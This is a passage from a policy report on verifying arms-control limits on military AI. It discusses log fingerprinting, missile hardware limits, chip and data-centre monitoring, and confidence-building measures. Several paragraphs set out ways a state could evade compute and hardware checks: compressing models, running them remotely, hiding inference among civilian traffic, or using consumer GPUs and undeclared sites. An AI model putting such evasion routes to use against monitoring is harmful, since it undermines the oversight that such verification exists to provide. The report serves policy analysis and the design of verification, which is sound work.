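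Inspectors could check the approval rule using evidence that becomes less sensitive with time. Each day, the army could publish a digital fingerprint of its log but keep the log secret. If it opened the log to inspectors after the war, they could use the fingerprints to confirm that nobody had altered the entries after publication. They could also compare the log with strikes that satellites and journalists had recorded. If outsiders had identified 1,000 strikes and the log contained approvals for only 940, at least 60 would need an explanation. This check would come too late to prevent violations, and it would expose missing approvals but not an officer who approved every target without looking at it.

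The missile rule is easier to enforce because a missile has limited room for a computer. A missile with eight gigabytes of memory can't run a 140-gigabyte model, so inspectors could check the hardware without knowing what software was on it. But engineers can compress the model to half a byte per weight, or 35 gigabytes, and a model with one billion weights needs only two gigabytes uncompressed. The army could also run the large model on the ground and radio instructions to the missile.

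*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a secure chip that could prove some facts about a weapon's software, such as the limits programmed into a drone. The paper calls this use speculative because it is difficult to verify that the chip is part of the weapon's control system. For example, an army could install a certified chip in a drone but use an ordinary computer to fly it.

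The limit on training is the rule that states have the best chance of checking, because large training runs need large buildings full of chips. But it is also the rule that has the least to do with targeting. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a training run nearly 16 times as large as the 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculated earlier for a model of this size. Once the model exists, the army can use it for targeting without further training.

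### Monitoring large computing sites

The number of chips in a data centre limits how much computation it can put into training a model in a given time. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors who can count the chips and confirm that nobody adds more can rule out a much larger training run at the site over that period.

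It is far harder to work out what the site is doing. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If the 70-billion-parameter model reads and writes 10,000 tokens for each report on a possible target, 10,000 reports take about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations. The site could in principle do this in less than four seconds, or in under six minutes at a hundredth of the efficiency. An army's reports could easily go unnoticed among the requests of a site's civilian customers.

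*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts inspecting data centres with inspecting nuclear facilities. Power stations use uranium that is less enriched than bombs require, so inspectors can tell the two uses apart by measuring enrichment. In a data centre, they would find no physical trace that distinguishes permitted computation from prohibited computation.

Engineers may be able to distinguish training a model from using it. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange data about changes to its weights. Answering a question usually needs fewer chips and less communication between them. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would therefore let inspectors limit the speed of connections between chips, so that a site could run existing models but not train large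 new ones. This might work for a treaty about training, but it would not help inspectors tell military use from civilian use. The rule would let both a hospital and an army question a model, and the connections between chips would look much the same in either case.

Several proposals try to make monitoring practical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates data-centre visits as possible with current technology but too labour-intensive to be continuous. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding form of audit, which includes short-notice visits and breaking open sample chips, is not yet feasible. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests remote video tours in which an auditor directs the camera, and audits of the computing power that cloud companies provide to each customer. Governments could try these methods on export controls before relying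 on them in a treaty.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's computers and the outside world, rather than each chip. Inspectors could later use the records to help check the owner's account of what the site was doing. The method wouldn't detect undeclared computers, so a state could still do prohibited work elsewhere.

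*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) surveys ways to track the specialised chips used for AI. It leaves out consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors, and it doesn't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Consumer cards matter for military use because two powerful gaming cards have enough memory for the 35-gigabyte version of the army's model, although they would run it slowly. A treaty that tracked only specialised chips could miss these cards.

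Most of these proposals are designs or feasibility assessments. None shows that inspectors could detect cheating by a determined government, and a method that works with a cooperative company may fail against an army with its own engineers and secret sites.

Daley considers a more modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare very large training runs in advance and let a joint body monitor them. Both could keep developing AI, but each would get some warning of what the other was building. He thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent. A country that hoped to win a decisive advantage would have little reason to warn its rival.

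Daley describes a cycle that might catch even a willing government. The government fears that inspection data will reveal too much, such as how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are, so it restricts the data. The other side becomes less certain that the government is complying and asks for more access, which increases the government's fear. Better analytical software can make this worse, because it helps inspectors find both violations and secrets.

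Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design the monitoring system to separate the information needed to check compliance from everything else. For example, the system might report only that no run exceeded the limit. The inspected country should also be able to see what the inspectors collected and kept. Researchers have reduced the information leaked in six small verification tasks, but Daley accepts that nobody has shown this would work against a hostile state.

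Governments must also agree on how much doubt about compliance they will accept, as in the nuclear test-ban talks. Opponents of a test ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. This was physically possible, but they made the assumptions most favourable to a cheater. An opponent of an AI treaty could similarly describe a hidden data centre without explaining where its chips and electricity would come from.

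Monitoring large computing sites could warn other states that a state is training a powerful new model. The warning would have to come quickly, because once the model exists, its owner can copy it to places the inspectors don't know about. Monitoring these sites is a poor way to enforce rules about how an army uses a model.

### When does arms control succeed?

Lamberth and Scharre group the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. A limit is desirable when states think a weapon's harm outweighs its military value and fear that others will respond in kind if they use it. It is feasible when the rule is clear, armed forces can comply, other states can check that they do, and few countries need to take part.

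Military value usually matters most in whether states accept a ban. States have given up chemical weapons much more readily than nuclear weapons because chemical weapons are less useful, even though nuclear weapons cause far more suffering. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) points out that the successful ban on permanently blinding lasers still allows lasers that dazzle people temporarily, so armies lost little by accepting it. A ban on foundation models in intelligence and planning would be much less attractive because the Pentagon already relies on them and expects large benefits.

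Clear rules are also difficult to write. Before the First World War, states banned projectiles that spread poison gas, but Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres and could claim this was technically legal. If a treaty defined foundation models by their number of weights, armies would have an incentive to build slightly smaller ones.

Armed forces may also break a rule by accident. Early in the Second World War, Germany and Britain avoided bombing each other's cities. In August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the restraint collapsed. An AI rule could be even easier to break by accident if all it took was one officer pasting a target list into an office chatbot.

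The number of countries that would need to take part depends on the rule. Only a few can train the most advanced models, so an agreement on very large training runs could start with the United States and China. Many more can download and run a model, so a rule on how countries use models would need far wider support.

Lamberth and Scharre find that the legal form of an agreement has made little difference to its success. States have kept informal limits and broken binding treaties, and their main reason for restraint was fear that others would retaliate in kind. But a government can't respond to a violation it doesn't know about, so this fear will do little to stop an army from secretly using a model to rank targets.

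Judged by these conditions, limits on particular weapons or on machines' visible behaviour have better prospects than a general ban on military foundation models. Daley's agreement on training might also succeed if both powers wanted it. But the political climate in 2026 was poor for any of these. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February, even though the two countries had decades of experience in counting the weapons it covered.

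### Measures that need no proof of compliance

Confidence-building measures can reduce some dangers without proof that any state has kept a limit. They encourage openness and cooperation instead of restricting what each side may have.

Lamberth and Scharre suggest an agreement on incidents involving autonomous vessels, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. It might require an uncrewed boat to keep a certain distance from a warship and signal clearly before using force. The warship's captain could see whether the boat obeyed without knowing if it ran a foundation model or a simple set of instructions. The boat's owner could still change its behaviour with a software update, but the next encounter would reveal the change.

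This approach works only for behaviour that others can see. Lamberth and Scharre note that an adversary probably could not observe restrictions on AI in nuclear command. Target selection has the same problem, since the people under attack can see the missile but not how they were chosen as targets.

The AI-incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 might help a government explain an accident before the other side retaliated, if the channel covers military systems. The other government would still have to decide whether to believe the explanation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* warns that the owner of a complex model may be unable to explain why it failed, or promise that it won't fail the same way again. An army that keeps good logs would at least have some evidence to share.

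A government can also announce limits on itself. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses American special access programmes, which protect the most secret weapons. For some of these programmes, the defense secretary can restrict reports to a handful of people in Congress. The United States could declare that it would use weapons developed with powerful AI only in response to aggression, and stop restricting reports on them in this way. More members of Congress could then see what the Pentagon was doing, so a violation would be harder to hide at home.

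Foreign governments couldn't check the programmes themselves, and they might misread the announcement. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a promise about new AI weapons could suggest that the weapons will soon exist. Rivals might then speed up their own work or consider attacking before the weapons were ready.
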